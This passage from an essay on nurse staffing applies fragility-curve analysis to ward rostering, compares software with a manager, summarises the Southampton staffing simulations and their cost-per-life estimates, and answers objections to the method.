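In the ward with the shared cause, the software always rosters ten nurses. A manager who makes the roster by hand hears about the flu going round the local schools, so she rosters eleven for half of the bad shifts. She also makes mistakes that the software doesn't, and rosters only nine nurses on one ordinary shift in five.

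| Chance of too few nurses | Ordinary shifts | Bad shifts | All shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 1.2% | 61.7% | 13.3% |
| Manager | 2.3% | 52.4% | 12.4% |

The manager and the software perform about equally well overall, though a trial in a quiet month would favour the software. Because they make different errors, combining them may work better than using either alone. If the manager may add nurses to the software's roster but not remove them, the overall chance falls to 11.4%. These figures are invented, and a real manager might spot far fewer than half of the bad shifts. A hospital can measure how many she spots by asking her to roster past weeks using only the information she would have had at the time.

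The same comparison works for diagnosis. The analyst delays the lab results by two hours, then counts how many deteriorating patients nurses find with the alert and without it. If nurses with the alert find fewer during the delay, perhaps because they are reassured when no alert appears, the hospital has found a weakness that it could not have found by measuring the alert's accuracy alone.

### Deciding what to change

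The remedy depends on where the curve gets steep. If absences alone are enough to make the ward fail, the hospital needs more nurses or a better way to call them in. If the failures come from hidden need, adding staff eases the problem without fixing its cause, and an independent check may be cheaper.

Suppose a charge nurse looks at the patients herself before the shift, and the manager adds an eleventh nurse whenever she finds the hidden need. If each nurse independently has a 10% chance of being absent, the extra nurse lowers the chance of having too few from 26.4% to 9.0%. If the charge nurse finds the need four times in five, the average chance is 12.4%. If she is rushed and finds it only half the time, as in the earlier example of an overloaded shift, it is 17.7%. The check is worth having in both cases, but the hospital should base its decision on the 17.7% figure.

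Limits on the software are often the cheapest change. The hospital can forbid it from assigning fewer than ten nurses, or from treating a patient's low score as current once observations are overdue. These limits restrict what the software can do when it is wrong, but they don't make it more accurate.

A hospital can also use the fragility curve to set the threshold for a stop rule, which tells staff when to stop relying on the software. If the hospital tolerates having too few nurses on up to 10% of shifts, the dashboard's curve allows an absence rate of up to about 11.5%. But if the patients actually need a ninth nurse, shortages reach 10% of shifts at an absence rate of about 5.5%, so a rule based on the dashboard would trigger far too late. The rule therefore needs a second trigger that doesn't depend on the acuity score, such as the share of observations that are overdue. It should switch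 staff to manual working only where the comparison showed that this does better.

### The Southampton simulations

The closest precedent is a pair of studies from the University of Southampton. *Costs and consequences of using average demand to plan baseline nurse staffing* (Saville, Monks and colleagues, 2020) simulated a year on 81 wards in four English hospital groups. For each shift, the model drew the number of patients and their needs from a year of real records and made 3% of registered nurses and 4% of assistants absent at random. It then tried to fill any gap by moving staff from overstaffed wards, then by requesting the hospital's own temporary staff, then by requesting agency staff. At short notice, these requests had a 5% to 45% chance of success, depending on the time of day and type of staff.

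The researchers compared three staffing plans. The low plan rostered enough staff for 80% of average demand and relied on flexible staff for the rest. The standard plan rostered for average demand, as staffing tools usually recommend. The high plan aimed to meet demand on 90% of days. The table shows the share of patient shifts (one patient on one shift) that were more than 15% short of nursing hours.

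| Plan | Limited temporary staff | Unlimited temporary staff | No temporary staff or moves between wards | Cost per patient-day, limited temporary staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 65% | 17% | 86% | £120 |
| Standard | 32% | 8% | 47% | £135 |
| High | 21% | 4% | 34% | £142 |

The standard plan left almost a third of patient shifts understaffed, even after the hospital had moved and hired whoever it could. The low plan was cheaper mainly because it left shifts unfilled. With unlimited temporary staff, its saving over the standard plan shrank from £15 to £2 per patient-day.

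The figures also suggest that understaffing rises faster as nursing hours are cut further. The high, standard and low plans provide an average of 7.3, 6.7 and 5.4 nursing hours per patient-day. Between the high and standard plans, each tenth of an hour removed adds about 1.8 percentage points to the understaffing rate. Between the standard and low plans, each tenth adds about 2.6. This calculation is rough because it uses averages, and under the standard plan the understaffing rate ranged from 7% on one ward to 80% on another.

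*Beyond ratios* (Griffiths, Saville and colleagues, 2021) extended the model to deaths and length of stay in three of the hospitals. Its estimate of how low staffing affects patients came from an earlier observational study.

| Temporary staff | Deaths under low plan, compared with standard | Deaths under high plan, compared with standard | Net cost per life saved, low to standard | Net cost per life saved, standard to high |
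|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +13.4% | −4.5% | £16,015 | £13,155 |
| Limited | +8.3% | −4.5% | £13,117 | £8,653 |
| Unlimited | +1.9% | −3.0% | £4,520 | £3,693 |

The abstract and the results table both give £8,653, though the text gives £9,506 in one place. The net cost accounts for the money hospitals save when patients go home sooner. With limited temporary staff, the high plan saved one life for every 665 patients admitted.

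Of all the assumptions about staffing, the supply of temporary staff mattered most. The low plan increased deaths by between 1.9% and 13.4%, depending on whether temporary staff were available, so a hospital with a lean roster relies on people it doesn't control. Changing the absence rate or the efficiency of temporary staff made little difference to costs or the number of understaffed shifts. The cost per life saved depended even more on how much low staffing increases the risk of death. At the low end of the plausible range for that effect, the high plan would cost about £27,000 per life saved instead of £8,653. Griffiths and colleagues would still consider £27,000 good value.

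Both studies compared staffing plans, so they don't show whether software does better than a manager. They also assumed that the Safer Nursing Care Tool measures need correctly on average, which rules out a hidden need for a ninth nurse. The estimate of deaths counts days of low staffing but not how low staffing was, so it can't show whether a severe shortage is disproportionately deadly.

The most important gap for a fragility analysis is that Saville and colleagues treated wards as independent of each other, and each shift as independent of the last. They acknowledge that any dependence would probably make shortages worse, but expect little change overall because staff moved between wards worked less than 1% of hours. That reasoning is fair for staff moved between wards, but temporary staff worked 7% of the hours under the standard plan, and during a flu outbreak every ward would request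 them on the same night. The chance of filling each request would then fall as requests increased. The true understaffing rates could be noticeably higher than 32%, and the low plan would probably be affected most, since temporary staff worked 16% of its hours.

### Objections to the method

If the analyst made up the 5%, 10% and 15%, the 9.6% she calculated from them is made up too. Every hospital has years of absence records to draw on, but nobody has data on how many illnesses an alert will miss after its next update. Engineers face the same problem with fragility curves. *Near-optimal planning using approximate dynamic programming to enhance post-hazard community resilience management* (2018) lists three sources for a curve: observed damage, modelling and expert opinion. An honest analysis would label each range with its source, so that readers can see which parts of the curve rest on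 opinion.

Taleb argues that the test for acceleration works even with inaccurate numbers, just as you can use a ruler with the wrong markings to see whether a child is growing, though not to measure the child's height. *Working With Convex Responses* (2022), which applies the idea to medicine, claims that this kind of measure tolerates errors of up to a factor of ten. In the roster example, that isn't true for the chance of failure. With a step of 5 points, H is +2.5 points if the usual absence rate is 10%, but −0.5 if it is really 25%, so underestimating the rate by a factor of 2.5 reverses the result. For missing hours, H is positive at any absence rate. The claim is therefore reasonable for a measure that includes severity, but unsafe for a probability alone. Taleb and colleagues recommend the measure only for ranking, and a hospital should use it the same way, because "ward B is more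 fragile than ward A" is a more reliable conclusion than "ward B will fail on 9.6% of shifts".

The analysis also misses any stressor that nobody thought of. Taleb and Douady concede that their test can't detect a variable that is missing from the model. Before July 2024, for example, a hospital might not have listed a faulty security update. Jin and Lee propose adding new threats to the tests as people find them, which helps only when a threat recurs.

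A partial remedy is to remove something without specifying a cause. The analyst takes away three nurses, every lab result for six hours, or the acuity score for a whole day, and observes the effect. Three missing nurses leave the example ward short whether the cause is flu, a strike or a closed bridge. The test measures how much loss the ward can take, which has a limited number of answers, so the analyst doesn't have to list every possible cause. It still wouldn't reveal a new kind of harm, such as software giving every ward the same wrong priority without anyone noticing.

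Spare capacity uses money that a hospital could spend on something else. One way to judge whether it is worthwhile is to estimate how many extra nurse shifts it takes to prevent one understaffed shift. In the roster example, if absences are independent, adding an eleventh nurse to every shift takes about 19 extra nurse shifts for each understaffed shift prevented. Adding a twelfth takes about 70, which few managers would accept. If absences share a cause, the figures are about 22 and 31, so the twelfth nurse is much easier to justify. A hospital that wrongly assumes independence will stop adding nurses too soon. Paying a few people to be on call during outbreaks may be cheaper than adding a nurse to every shift.

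Griffiths and colleagues add that a spare nurse is rarely idle, because she can go to another ward or give her own patients more care. A harder problem for their argument is that many hospitals can't find enough nurses at any price. They reply that a lean roster doesn't solve this, which seems right, because a hospital that actually covered its gaps with temporary staff would need almost as many nursing hours in total. A hospital that can't recruit will still need to close beds or accept more understaffed shifts, and it can use the curve to estimate how many.

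The last objection is that existing methods already do all this. Researchers have built uncertainty into rostering for years. For example, Zhang, Tang and Lau (2025), in *A Nurse Staffing and Scheduling Problem with Bounded Flexibility and Demand Uncertainty*, use data from a surgical ward in Singapore to make a first roster and prepare adjustments for many possible levels of patient demand. *Beyond Resource Expansion* maps how a hospital's functions depend on each other and estimates how well the hospital would cope with a surge. STPA also does part of this, though it doesn't estimate likelihoods.

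Much of this objection is correct. No single step here is new, and a hospital with a good staffing simulation shouldn't replace it with a fragility analysis. But an optimiser finds the best roster for assumed levels of demand, and someone still has to test what happens to that roster when demand differs from them. None of these methods, as published, models how a missed diagnosis affects the number of nurses on the ward. A hospital that already has an STPA diagram and a simulation like Southampton's could model this if it also let missed illnesses lower the measured need for nurses and let absences rise on every ward at once.
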